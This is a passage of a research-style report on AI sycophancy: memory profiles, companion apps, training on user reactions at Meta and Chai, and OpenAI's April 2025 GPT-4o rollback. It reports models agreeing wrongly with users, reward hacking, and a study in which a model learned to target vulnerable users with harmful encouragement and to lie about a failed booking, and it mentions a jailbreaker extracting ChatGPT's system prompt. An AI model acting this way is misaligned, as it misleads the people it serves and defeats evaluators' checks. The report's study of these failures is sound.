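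This makes the problem easier to catch than the one in OLMo 3's preference data, where a developer could have read every pair and found nothing wrong. Anyone who read the rule for social harmony would have seen that it rewards leaving factual errors uncorrected. A developer who read the rule and still used it would have made inappropriate agreement an explicit training goal. That is "designed" in the strongest sense, even if the developer had asked only for harmony. If the developer had let a model write the rule and never read it, the fault would be emergent, though reading the rule could have prevented it. The experiment shows that this can happen, but not that any company's rules contain such sentences.

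### User profiles and memory

Many assistants now store information about their users and give it to the model with each new question. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested how this affects 14 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, xAI and Meta. They wrote 3,298 messages in the voices of invented people, each containing a claim that called for correction or caution. The models answered each message on its own, and again with various kinds of background added.

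| What the model read before the message | Change in inappropriate agreement (points) |
|---|---|
| A one-paragraph profile of the same person | +6.97 |
| That profile, then a long conversation with the same person | +3.53 |
| That profile, then a long exchange about maths, science and coding | +2.42 |
| A long personal conversation, no profile | +1.70 to +2.55 |
| A profile of somebody else | Little change |
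| The maths, science and coding exchange alone | −1.45 |

The long texts ran to 32,000 tokens. A stranger's profile and a long technical exchange did not raise agreement, so the increase can't come merely from having a profile or more text to read. A personal conversation did raise agreement, even one with a different invented person. Bhattacharjee and colleagues take this to mean that any social material makes a model more likely to agree, and that a fitting profile adds to the effect.

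All 14 models showed an increase, but its size varied widely. It was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini. On average, the models were no more careful when the stakes were higher. The effect was 6.99 points for high-stakes claims and 6.94 for medium-stakes ones. The user's manner mattered more than the profile. Even without a profile, models agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of messages from people who seemed closed to disagreement and 14.0% of messages from people who seemed open to it.

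The researchers describe the experiment as a stress test. They wrote each message to get a model to agree with that particular person, and put the person's profile immediately before it. Real stored memories are patchier and often irrelevant to the question. The 6.97-point figure therefore measures how sensitive models can be, and the rise in everyday use may well be smaller. According to Bhattacharjee and colleagues' summary, a separate study by Shomik Jain and colleagues, presented at a 2026 conference on human-computer interaction, also found that models agreed with users more when they had earlier conversation or a stored profile.

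Companies have reasons to add memory that are unrelated to flattery, since few people want to explain their job or their allergies every time. Extra agreement is again a side effect, this time of a product decision. OpenAI's Model Spec addresses it only indirectly, because OpenAI says the Spec describes the model rather than the whole product and lists memory among the features outside it. A model tested with an empty memory could pass every test of the Spec and still flatter the people it has information about. Developers could test with realistic profiles, or withhold the profile when a question calls for a factual correction, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest. The variation between models is encouraging because it shows that a model can read a profile and barely change its standards.

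### Companions and general assistants

Some companies make warmth a deliberate aim. Ibrahim and colleagues cite Replika and Character.ai as services that explicitly design their models for friendship and romantic intimacy. A user who signs up for an affectionate companion has asked for that warmth, unlike someone who asks a general assistant to check a business plan.

A companion could in principle tell users when they have behaved badly, as a good friend does, so a company that makes one hasn't necessarily chosen inappropriate agreement. But the evidence on warmth training suggests that making a companion this candid will be hard. Ibrahim and colleagues expect many companion developers to use methods like theirs, and they consider their test conservative because they trained on ordinary conversations rather than intimate ones. They also found early signs that warm models are more likely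 to side with users wrongly when giving personal advice.

A companion company also has the clearest motive to use flattery to keep users, because its income depends on their attachment. But building a product for intimacy does not show that anyone compared a more flattering version with a less flattering one and chose the more flattering one because people came back to it.

Flattering users and isolating them from other people are harms that often occur together in these products, but OpenAI's rules treat them differently. A business that builds a companion on OpenAI's models can switch off the rule against sycophancy. It can't switch off the root rule that the assistant may not form a relationship that weakens the user's capacity or desire for human ones. In one example, a user thinks of giving up on friends who "never understand me anyway", and the forbidden answer agrees that people let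 you down and suggests focusing on "what you already have here with me".

### When a side effect counts as a choice

After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had designed ChatGPT's personality to be useful, supportive and respectful, and that such qualities "can have unintended side effects". A company can foresee a side effect it doesn't intend. A drug company doesn't want its allergy tablets to make people drowsy, but if it knows that they do and sells them anyway, it has chosen to sell tablets that cause drowsiness, and it would be odd for it to say the drowsiness merely happened.

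The comparison only works if the company knew of the danger. By February 2025 OpenAI was asking for empathy and warning against sycophancy in the same document, so it knew that sycophancy was a risk. That doesn't mean it knew a warmer style would add seven errors per hundred questions, a figure Ibrahim and colleagues published in July 2025. In 2026 Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured the effect of stored profiles and the smaller effect of grading rules. A company that now makes its assistant warmer without measuring the effect on accuracy can't plausibly claim to be surprised by the result.

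Stretching the word "choice" this far is risky. Developers have known in general terms since at least 2021 that training on approval can produce flattery. If that were enough, every sycophantic answer since then would count as designed, and the distinction would be useless. Under a stricter test, sycophancy counts as a choice only if the team made a particular decision, that decision had a known link to more inappropriate agreement, and the team could have done something else. OLMo 3's preference pairs fail this test, since nobody had yet shown that such pairs increase capitulation. Training for warmth passes it today, because a developer can compare a warm version with a plainer one before release and see what the warmth makes worse. How much blame the company deserves for such a choice is a separate question, and depends partly on what it did to reduce the harm.

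A developer could reduce errors without making the assistant cold, either by keeping the warmth and adding training examples of kind disagreement, or by accepting slightly less warmth for slightly fewer errors. Both choices involve deciding how much accuracy to give up for a more pleasant manner. A team that releases the warm version without checking its accuracy has also made that decision, but without knowing how much accuracy it gave up.

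## Live user reactions as a training signal and a test

A company that makes its assistant warmer can learn within days how users respond. It can see whether they click thumbs up or down, leave an emoji, ask for a different answer, keep talking, or return the next day. These signals cost almost nothing to collect, and they come from actual users.

Companies use live user reactions both to train models and to test them. In training, the reactions can replace or supplement raters' choices as data for a reward model. Before a launch, the same or closely related reactions serve as the score in an A/B test. OpenAI used reactions in both ways for the update it withdrew in April 2025.

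In this invented example, an assistant has 1,000 conversations, and in 100 of them the user is mistaken about something. The old version corrects the mistaken users, and 5 of them click thumbs up, as do 90 of the other 900 users. The new version, trained on thumbs-up clicks, agrees with the mistaken users, and 15 of them click thumbs up, while nothing else changes. The A/B test shows approval rising from 95 clicks to 105, an increase of more than 10%, and every extra click comes from someone who got a wrong answer. Experts checking the answers would have found 100 new errors, but the A/B test can't detect them because it measures thumbs-up clicks, the same signal used to train the new version.

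A/B tests are very good at establishing cause. Each user gets a version at random, so if the two groups differ by more than chance would produce, the new version caused the difference. This doesn't by itself show whether the difference is good for users.

### Training on heart reactions at Meta

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed public account of training on live reactions. The researchers worked with the Meta AI chatbot, where users can press and hold a message to leave a heart. About 0.1% of the chatbot's messages get one.

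They wanted a signal that was plentiful, clearly positive and linked to long-term satisfaction. They measured satisfaction by retention, defined as whether a new user was active between 8 and 14 days after first using the chatbot. When a user's share of hearts on the first day was 10 percentage points higher, the odds of retention were 8% higher. For thumbs up the odds were 5% higher, and for thumbs down 7% lower. If 30% of users normally come back, 8% higher odds means that about 31.6% do.

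This is a weak reason to train on hearts. It compares different users, and those who give hearts may have liked the chatbot from the start. If so, getting more hearts from other users might not bring any of them back. Ten points is also a very large change for a reaction that one message in a thousand receives. The strongest training in the study raised the rate by 0.028 points. If the share is counted per message, that increase would raise the odds of retention by about 0.02%, even if hearts did cause people to return.

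Han and colleagues trained a reward model on a million examples to predict whether an answer would get a heart. They then trained three versions of a Llama 3 model that differed only in the weight on this prediction (0, 0.1 or 0.3). Two other reward models scored helpfulness and safety, which had weights of 0.7 and 0.3 in all three versions. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

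| | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million answers | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Needless refusals | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts rose by 9.7% and 28%. The 9.7% gain is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.7% to 19%. This interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent even though one user can send many.

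According to the paper's introduction, the 28% gain came "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", but that version's helpfulness score fell by 16%. The percentage is hard to interpret because only differences between such scores are meaningful. On the usual Bradley–Terry scale, a gap of 0.25 means raters would prefer the answer from the version without hearts about 56% of the time. For the version with the 0.1 weight, which Han and colleagues call a healthy balance, the figure is about 52%.

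The goodbyes came from the data, where messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart because people often leave one as they finish a conversation. The version trained most strongly on hearts began to add lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" and repeatedly said goodbye to a user typing gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the one that wasn't. Han and colleagues call the goodbyes reward hacking, which means raising a score without providing what the score is supposed to measure.

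They also propose using the reward model to screen new versions before release. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score on 10,000 fixed prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts in live tests, so a company could block a version that would earn fewer hearts before any user saw it. They add that this screening should be used alongside checks of helpfulness, factuality, safety and instruction following, because on its own it would give too much weight to a positive tone.

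None of those ten versions had been trained to earn hearts, and a good predictor can fail once models are trained to maximize it. In the two versions that were trained on hearts, the predicted rate rose by 18% and 33% and the real rate by 9.7% and 28%, so the prediction was right about the direction but overestimated the increase. A gate based on hearts alone would still have ranked the version with the most goodbyes first. Any version trained to score well with a reward model is also likely to pass a test that uses the same reward model.

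### Cheerfulness is not sycophancy

Han and colleagues report results for heart reactions, helpfulness, safety violations, needless refusals, length and tone, but no test of sycophancy, although other researchers had published several by 2023. Their model became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but a cheerful answer can still disagree with the user. One answer that their reward model scored highly urged a user to leave a life on the streets and build a different future.

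Sycophancy may also have risen. The reward model was poor at telling factual answers from false ones, so it would have lowered the score of a pleasant falsehood only slightly. It sometimes marked down justified refusals, because people seldom put a heart on a refusal. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, where people are likely to bring up their own quarrels. The person leaving the heart had usually written the prompt, and Shapira and colleagues expect such raters to favour agreement most.

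Running the published sycophancy tests on all three versions would have largely settled the matter. The tests would have added little work to an experiment that trained each version on 256 high-end chips for a day or two. In the terms of the earlier table of evidence, the team measured approval but not sycophancy. A company could come to tolerate sycophancy this way without noticing it, but the missing test isn't evidence that these models were sycophantic.

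### What an A/B test can catch

Meta's later work includes a case in which a live test did catch a fault in training. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe 15 successive versions of the model behind the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The stated goal was engagement. For each of the eight versions deployed after the public launch, the team ran a seven-day test and calculated

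lift = (average in the test group ÷ average in the control group − 1) × 100%

They did this for breadth (roughly the share of days on which a user engaged) and depth (the amount of engagement among people who engaged). Seven of the eight versions did better than the one they were tested against, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth.

Version 12 was the exception. A reward model trained on user traffic gave it a 70.7% win rate over the previous version, well above the usual 50% to 65%. But with live users, depth fell by 2.9% and breadth barely changed. Training had produced answers that the reward model overrated. The team then set a 65% limit on the win rate and treated anything higher as a warning.

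So an A/B test can show that a reward model no longer predicts what users do, but not that the company has chosen the wrong thing to predict. Version 12 would have passed the test if it had raised engagement by flattering people.

An A/B test also only measures the difference between two versions. If both flatter users equally, it shows no difference in flattery. If, hypothetically, each of eight releases adds one percentage point of inappropriate agreement, no single comparison looks alarming, but the total increase is eight points. Comparing each new version with a much older one as well would reveal the increase, provided someone measures agreement.

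Nie and colleagues also considered directly rewarding predicted thumbs-up clicks and predicted continued conversation in reinforcement learning, as Han's team had done with hearts, but judged both unsuitable. Users tended to click thumbs up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and flattery are common, and Nie and colleagues compare the result to ChatGPT's sycophancy problem. Instead, they used the two predictions to help pick which answers went into the training data.

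That was a sensible retreat, but the main traits they tracked from version to version still did not include sycophancy. They did track positive sentiment, which rose from about 45% of answers to 60%, and a "preachy" tone, which fell from about 25% to under 18%. Few people like being lectured by a chatbot, but without also tracking unearned agreement, the team could not tell how many of the preachy answers that disappeared had been justified objections.

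### When people come back because it works

There is a good case for listening to users, because someone who runs the code or cooks the recipe soon finds out whether the answer worked, while a paid rater never does. Returning to an assistant isn't proof that it flatters, since people also go back to a good mechanic. Han and colleagues argue that expert annotators following a company's guidelines may not share everyday users' priorities, and they are right that guidelines are a proxy too.

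An earlier experiment gives this some support. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, ran it on a Chai Research app whose chatbots play friends, mentors and fictional characters. They used best-of-N selection, with a small reward model choosing among four replies to each message. They tested three reward models, each trained to predict a different user reaction, on separate groups of new users for 30 days. The table shows the changes relative to a group whose chatbot had no reward model.

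| The reward model predicted that the user would... | Conversation length | Retention on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| keep talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| do both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes, so if 10% of users in the comparison group were still active on day 30, the best reward model would raise that to about 13%. The retention figures have a margin of about 4.5 points either way.

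Asking for a different reply is a sign of dissatisfaction. Choosing replies that people were less likely to reject in this way (the middle row) hardly lengthened conversations, but it increased retention by twice as much as choosing replies that kept people talking. It seems more likely that users came back because the chatbot worked better than because they found it hard to stop using it.

Avoiding bad replies seems to have lengthened conversations more than producing excellent ones did. Choosing replies likely to get at least two of four stars made conversations 8.7% longer. Choosing replies likely to get all four made them only 1.2% longer, which is within the margin of error.

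Irvine and colleagues did not measure sycophancy either. Users of a companion app might ask for a different reply because the first one was gibberish or because it disagreed with them, and they click the same button in both cases. The underlying model was also weak by current standards and produced a lot of gibberish. The same measure could mean something different today, because most replies are fluent and users are more likely to object to what they say. The paper is also unfinished in places, with an "X" where some figures should be.

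The researchers hoped to build a "data fly-wheel", in which they would keep retraining both the chatbot and the reward model on the latest conversations. Three years later, Nie and colleagues described such a system running at Meta, with paid annotators' preferences as its main reward.

Return visits are probably the best evidence of usefulness when the user can see whether the answer worked. A programmer has a reason to leave if the assistant's code fails. Someone who asks whether he treated a friend badly may never hear her side, and so have no reason to leave an assistant that wrongly reassures him.

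### Harm to a small group

Average scores can also hide what happens to a few people. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) built an extreme example in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with a version of Llama 3 that already had safety training, collected positive and negative feedback from users simulated by another AI model, retrained the Llama model on that feedback and repeated the process.

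In one setting, simulated users talked to the model as they might to a therapist, and some wanted encouragement to take drugs, steal or be violent. The researchers made 2% of the users "gameable", meaning they gave positive feedback for harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from their background descriptions and encouraged them, while still giving everyone else suitable advice. The descriptions portrayed the 2% as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the result also held when the researchers removed that clue.

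The targeting made the fault very hard to detect. After training, the model scored about the same as before on the sycophancy tests that Sharma and colleagues had devised. A company could therefore add a standard sycophancy test to its release process and still miss this behaviour.

An A/B test would be unlikely to detect the harm either. Suppose 40% of users normally return, but harm to the vulnerable 2% cuts their rate to 30%. Overall retention falls by only 0.2 points. In a test with 10,000 users in each group, chance alone typically moves the difference by about 0.7 points. And if the encouragement makes vulnerable users return more often, their extra visits count as a small success.

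Williams and colleagues tried two remedies, and neither fully worked. They mixed ordinary safety data into the training, but even when it made up three-quarters of the total, the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting hardly fell. The models did better on standard safety tests, though, which could give a developer false confidence. The researchers also used an AI judge to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in a setting where the assistant tried to book a trip and the booking tool failed, the model learned to talk the user out of going, whereas without the judge it had learned to say that the booking had succeeded, since the user couldn't see the error.

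The experiment showed that an ordinary training method can find users who reward such answers, if they exist. It didn't measure how many real people would, because the researchers wrote the rules for how the simulated users reacted. The following year, Han and colleagues trained on real reactions and saw nothing as sinister, only a model that was more cheerful and said goodbye too often. But they compared averages and read sample conversations, and did not report results for vulnerable users separately. We don't yet know whether live feedback produces the targeted behaviour in a real product.

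### Advice that people like and what it does to them

Neither Meta nor Chai Research looked at what happened to users after they reacted. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, did so in three experiments with 2,405 people, which *Science* published in March 2026. (Two of the three were already in their 2025 preprint.)

In two of the experiments, participants imagined being in a quarrel where a Reddit forum had judged them in the wrong. They read either an answer that took their side or one that agreed with the forum. In the remaining experiment, 800 people talked with an AI model for eight rounds about a real conflict from their past. The table gives the estimated effect of the sycophantic version on scales from 1 to 7.

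| | Imagined quarrel, first experiment | Imagined quarrel, second experiment | Own past conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair things | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the answer | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of using it again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

A company that ran an A/B test on these two assistants would see roughly the bottom two rows, but not the top two, and would launch the sycophantic assistant. It would also get no feedback from the other person in the quarrel. When participants wrote to that person, 75% of those who had received the critical answer apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received the flattering one.

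In the first experiment, Cheng and colleagues also varied the tone, making some answers warm and human and others neutral and machine-like. Whether the answer took people's side affected how much they felt in the right and wanted to make amends, but tone made no significant difference. This is another reason not to read the extra exclamation marks in Meta's heart experiment as sycophancy. In the second experiment, telling people that the answer came from an AI rather than a human lowered their opinion of it but not its influence on them.

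The experiments have important limits. Participants only said how likely they were to return, and except for the letters, the effects on conduct are intentions reported straight afterwards. One assistant approved of the user and the other disapproved, with no neutral version for comparison, so part of each gap may come from criticism rather than flattery.

A later study by Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, suggests that this matters. It shares two authors with the *Science* paper and compared a sycophantic assistant with one that gave several perspectives and took no side. In an experiment with 1,099 people, a single conversation with the sycophantic assistant did not make them blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. Cheng and colleagues measured different outcomes, but the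 contrast makes it more likely that the critical answers caused part of the effect in the *Science* experiments. Still, a flattering assistant leaves out that criticism even when the user really is in the wrong.

### Harm that comes after the test

Ibrahim and colleagues also followed 1,364 people for three weeks. They assigned some to have 12 conversations about personal problems with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging assistant, and the rest to use no assistant. After each conversation, people with the sycophantic assistant tended to feel better and more understood, and to find it more helpful, than those with the other assistants. But over the three weeks they reported being less satisfied with their real social lives than the neutral group (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They did not spend less time with other people.

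The drop is small, and the researchers had listed it in advance as an exploratory outcome, so the result needs to be replicated. They found no effect on general emotional well-being. Yet a company would misread this pattern in a product test, because users reported only favourable things about the conversations, and no company logs how people feel about an evening with their friends.

In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three kinds of assistant without labels, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. They mostly said that it understood them best, but were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. Their choice is therefore not good evidence that they found its advice better, and the same may be true of a thumbs-up.

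Longer studies are rare and harder to interpret. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed users of the companion service Character.AI twice, about a year apart. It linked sustained companionship with less contact with people and, through that, with lower well-being. Only 439 of the original 1,182 participants answered the second survey. The researchers corrected for the dropouts statistically, but they could not randomly assign people to a year of companionship, and companionship isn't the same as flattery.

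Companies have practical reasons to prefer short tests. To measure 30-day retention, Chai Research had to keep each group of users on the same version for a month. Irvine and colleagues call this measure challenging and expensive. A team that releases a new version every few weeks can't easily wait a month to test each one, so it relies on clicks and a week of activity.

Running the test for longer with the same measure would not solve the problem. If people come to find their friends less satisfying and turn to the assistant more, retention rises, and the longer the test lasts, the better the assistant looks. The test needs a different measure. A company could keep a small group on an older version for several months, have independent graders check both groups' conversations for inappropriate agreement, and ask users some weeks later how the advice worked out, including any effect on their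 relationships.

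## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI used users' live reactions both to train and to judge the GPT-4o update. The update flattered people so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI explained the mistake briefly on 29 April and at much greater length on 2 May. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation published in November, added the recollections of more than 40 current and former employees. Some spoke with the company's approval, and others spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs.

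Both accounts warrant some caution, because OpenAI was explaining its own failure to its customers, and the story reflects rather well on employees who remember having had doubts. But the accounts agree on most of the sequence of events, including several points that embarrass the company.

### Building the update

On 27 March, OpenAI changed ChatGPT's default model to a version of GPT-4o that staff called GG. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, engineers made many candidates for the next update, using slightly different recipes. They wanted gains in science, coding and vaguer traits such as intuition, and they were also working on ChatGPT's memory. They kept a handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety. One of these, HH, became the April update.

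OpenAI says its engineers test many small changes separately, then combine them in one model and evaluate it for launch. The April changes included fresher data, a revised use of memory and an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each had looked beneficial on its own, but the company believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". OpenAI does not say what that primary signal consisted of.

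The arithmetic of amplification shows how changes that look harmless one at a time could do this. In the theory by Shapira and colleagues, with equal rewards within each group of answers,

odds of flattery after training = odds before × exp(β × reward gap)

where the gap is the flattering answer's reward minus the frank answer's. Suppose (all these figures are invented) that the gap is −0.12, that the model starts out flattering people 20% of the time, and that β is 10. Training then cuts flattery to 7%. Now suppose that each of three changes moves the gap by +0.05. Any one of them alone leaves the gap at −0.07 and flattery at 11%, which a team might well accept in exchange for some other improvement. All three together make the gap +0.03, and flattery rises to 25%. Training that used to reduce flattery now increases it.

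This makes OpenAI's explanation plausible, but it only covers how the fault arose. It doesn't explain why OpenAI still launched the combined model after a full review.

### What each check could detect

OpenAI described its checks in the post of 2 May. The table sets out what each could find and how much power it had.

| Check | What it could detect | Power to stop a launch | Result in April |
|---|---|---|---|
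| Fixed test sets | Weak maths, coding, chat or general usefulness, and some faults of personality | Low scores could eliminate a candidate, but OpenAI doesn't call these tests blocking | Generally good |
| "Vibe checks" by experienced staff | Anything a person notices in conversation, including flattery | Advisory | Some testers said the model felt slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly direct harm by malicious users | Blocking | No failure reported |
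| Tests for hallucination and deception | False or misleading answers | Mainly used to track progress | Not reported |
| Frontier-risk tests and red teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour) | Severe dangers such as help with cyberattacks or bioweapons, and new kinds of risk | Not stated; used only for frontier models or, in the case of red teaming, risky new products | Not reported |
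| A/B test | Changes in clicks, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use | Advisory, but it carried the decision | Users seemed to like the model |

The blocking tests mostly checked whether a user with bad intentions could get dangerous help. Sycophancy often hurts the user, who may have no bad intentions. If someone describes a foolish business plan and the assistant calls it brilliant, a test built around malicious requests would pass the answer, because the user asked for nothing forbidden.

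Staff conversations were therefore the check most likely to catch flattery, but they had no formal power to block a release. OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy, although it had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o "for a while". Its Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025, edition dated 11 April) was also supposed to guide the model's behaviour. The company's researchers were studying related problems, such as mirroring the user and emotional reliance, but that work had not become part of the release process. Hill and Valentino-DeVries add that staff were already developing sycophancy tests when HH came out.

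OpenAI could have tested the update for sycophancy with existing questions. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), an account of the case by four former US government technologists, points to two public sets, one that Anthropic built in 2022 and one by Sharma and colleagues. Steven Adler, who once led OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities, writes in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* that OpenAI "definitely should have had tests for sycophancy", but he also asks what such tests would have shown.

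Anthropic's 2022 questions might not have caught the fault, because they measure whether a model repeats the political or philosophical views that a user has stated. A model could do well on them and still overpraise every business plan. Sharma and colleagues' test of feedback on arguments and poems comes closer to what HH did wrong. OpenAI could also have written prompts from the examples in its own Spec and compared HH's answers with GG's. This would have taken little work, and the fault was so glaring that even a crude test might have caught it.

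### The decision to launch

Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users in the A/B test preferred HH's answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. By then, daily and weekly return rates had become an important measure for the product team under Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT. Turley had introduced usage tracking in early 2023, which he said was controversial among the company's researchers, who didn't see why it mattered whether people used their demonstrations. An OpenAI spokesperson told the reporters that the company tracks return visits because they show that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to.

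OpenAI had some reason to be less confident about that. In autumn 2024, its safety researchers and a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people for a month. On average, the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes. Lonely or troubled people may use it more, so this doesn't show that heavy use caused those outcomes, but it made it unclear whether a rise in daily visits was a good sign.

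Choosing the winner of an A/B test is also a form of optimisation, similar to best-of-N selection but applied to whole models instead of single answers. Suppose five candidates reach the test, and half the variation in how much users like them comes from flattery and half from unrelated qualities. If both are normally distributed, the winner will on average be about 0.8 standard deviations more flattering than the average candidate, even if nobody measured or wanted flattery. For HH, this selection came on top of training that had already rewarded thumbs-up clicks.

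HH still had to go through a vibe check by Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone. A member of that team told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team found HH "off" because it pushed too hard to keep the conversation going and validated users in over-the-top language.

OpenAI's managers then had to decide whether testers' subjective doubts alone justified holding back an update with good test results. OpenAI says it launched the update "due to the positive signals from the users who tried out the model", and it now calls this the wrong decision.

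The question was reasonable. Testers' impressions are often wrong, and staff who have spent years shaping a chatbot's voice may dislike any change to it. A company that stopped a release over every vague concern would seldom release anything. But the managers had more options than launching or cancelling. They could have asked the testers to write down what bothered them, had someone grade a few hundred of HH's answers for unearned praise, and launched a week later if the doubts proved unfounded. GG was running in the meantime, and other candidates had reached the A/B test. Neither account mentions a deadline that would have ruled out a week's delay.

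Georgetown Law's brief cites, as context for the launch, a *Financial Times* report from 10 April that OpenAI had sharply cut the time and resources it spent on safety testing. The reported cuts may be a sign of the pressure on staff, but they explain little about HH because OpenAI had no sycophancy test to cut short.

### From launch to rollback

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. In its release notes, it said the model was better at choosing when to save memories and at solving problems in science and mathematics, and that "subtle changes" made it more proactive and better at guiding conversations. This proactive manner may be why Model Behavior had found the model too eager to keep talking. Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote on X that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality".

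Complaints came almost at once. One user asked, as a joke, whether a cafe for soggy cereal was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Another proposed selling "shit on a stick". VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) reports that the model called the idea genius and suggested investing $30,000. In a more serious case cited by Georgetown Law, a user claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT said it was proud of the user for speaking the truth so clearly. Some of these users were only testing the model, but it responded as if they were sincere.

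OpenAI says it watched early usage and feedback for two days and that by Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions given to the model before every conversation. OpenAI didn't publish the text, but a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator got the model to reveal it before and after the change, and Willison (2025) compared the two versions. The change replaced an instruction to match the user's "vibe" and tone with one to be direct and avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery".

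On Monday, OpenAI began to replace HH with GG, the older version. This took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable. Free users got GG first and paying users afterwards, according to BGR's *The ChatGPT Personality Update That Drove Everyone Crazy Was Finally Fixed*. The teams that worked on ChatGPT met in a makeshift war room in San Francisco to find the cause.

The flattery was so crude that users found in a weekend what the company's review had missed. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group concerned with AI risk, said people were talking about GPT-4o because it was "really, really bad at being a sycophant". GG's reception supports his point, since it was also too sycophantic but had been the default for about four weeks without a comparable outcry.

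On the Sunday, Altman wrote in a post quoted by Fortune that "the last couple of" GPT-4o updates had made the personality too sycophantic and annoying. Those updates were HH and, before it, GG, so his criticism also covered the version OpenAI restored. Hill and Valentino-DeVries read the remark this way too. They explain that OpenAI went back no further than GG, the March version, because it had brought gains in maths, science and coding that the company did not want to lose. In its own posts, OpenAI says only that the restored version was "more balanced", which could be true even if it still flattered people too much.

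In an emergency it is sensible to return to the last version known to run reliably, and OpenAI said it was testing further fixes. But the company knowingly gave its users (500 million a week, by its own count) a model that its chief executive had just described as too sycophantic.

### Where the accounts conflict

The accounts conflict most importantly over what the testers told their colleagues. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the Model Behavior team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem of sycophancy.

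Both statements could be true. A chat channel may not count as part of the formal testing, or its members may never have put the word in the assessment that managers read. The reporters mention the channel before the launch decision but give no date for it, so it could have dealt with GPT-4o in general, and OpenAI admits to discussions of that kind. OpenAI may also have chosen its words to make the warning sound vaguer than it was, or employees looking back after six months of bad news may remember it as sharper.

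How we judge the managers depends on whether they overrode a hunch that HH felt odd or a report that it was sycophantic, and so broke one of the company's published rules. The channel's messages, with their dates and the names of the people who could read them, would probably show what the managers were told. Without them, the safest reading is that people close to the launch were worried about sycophancy and managers knew of some doubts, but we can't tell whether the people who decided heard the word "sycophantic".

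OpenAI's account of when it noticed the problem is also a little generous to the company. The Star's *Sam Altman admitted that ChatGPT has become 'annoying.' Here's why* (2025) reports that on Friday, the day the rollout finished, someone on X complained that the model had been "feeling very yes-man like lately". Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed and said he would fix it. The new model had been out for a day at most, so a complaint about how ChatGPT had felt "lately" may well have been about GG. Either way, Altman accepted on Friday that ChatGPT had a fault that OpenAI says became clear on Sunday.

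The posts also differ on how new the training signal was. On 29 April, OpenAI said it normally used thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to help shape its models, but had focused too much on short-term feedback this time. Three days later, it said the update had introduced an additional reward signal. Willison (2025) was surprised that OpenAI had apparently not used the clicks this way before, since it had collected them for years. Perhaps earlier updates used them in a weaker way, such as choosing training examples. In its August 2024 release notes, OpenAI had already mentioned experiments with research methods based on user feedback, and had presented an update mainly as one that users tended to prefer.

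OpenAI's account also contains a smaller discrepancy that is hard to explain. The company apologised for not announcing the update proactively and said it hadn't done so because it expected the change to be subtle. But Altman had announced the update on X and named personality as one of the two things it improved.

### The unproven cause

Employees offered several explanations in the first few days. Aidan McLaughlin, who designs models at OpenAI, said on X that the update had launched with a system message that had unintended effects. This suggested that the line about matching the user's vibe was to blame, but OpenAI later said that it was not the cause, and Willison noted reports that it had been in the prompt for much longer. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the teams in the war room examined what had gone into HH and concluded that they had given too much weight to exchanges that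 users liked. The post of 2 May attributes the problem to several changes in combination.

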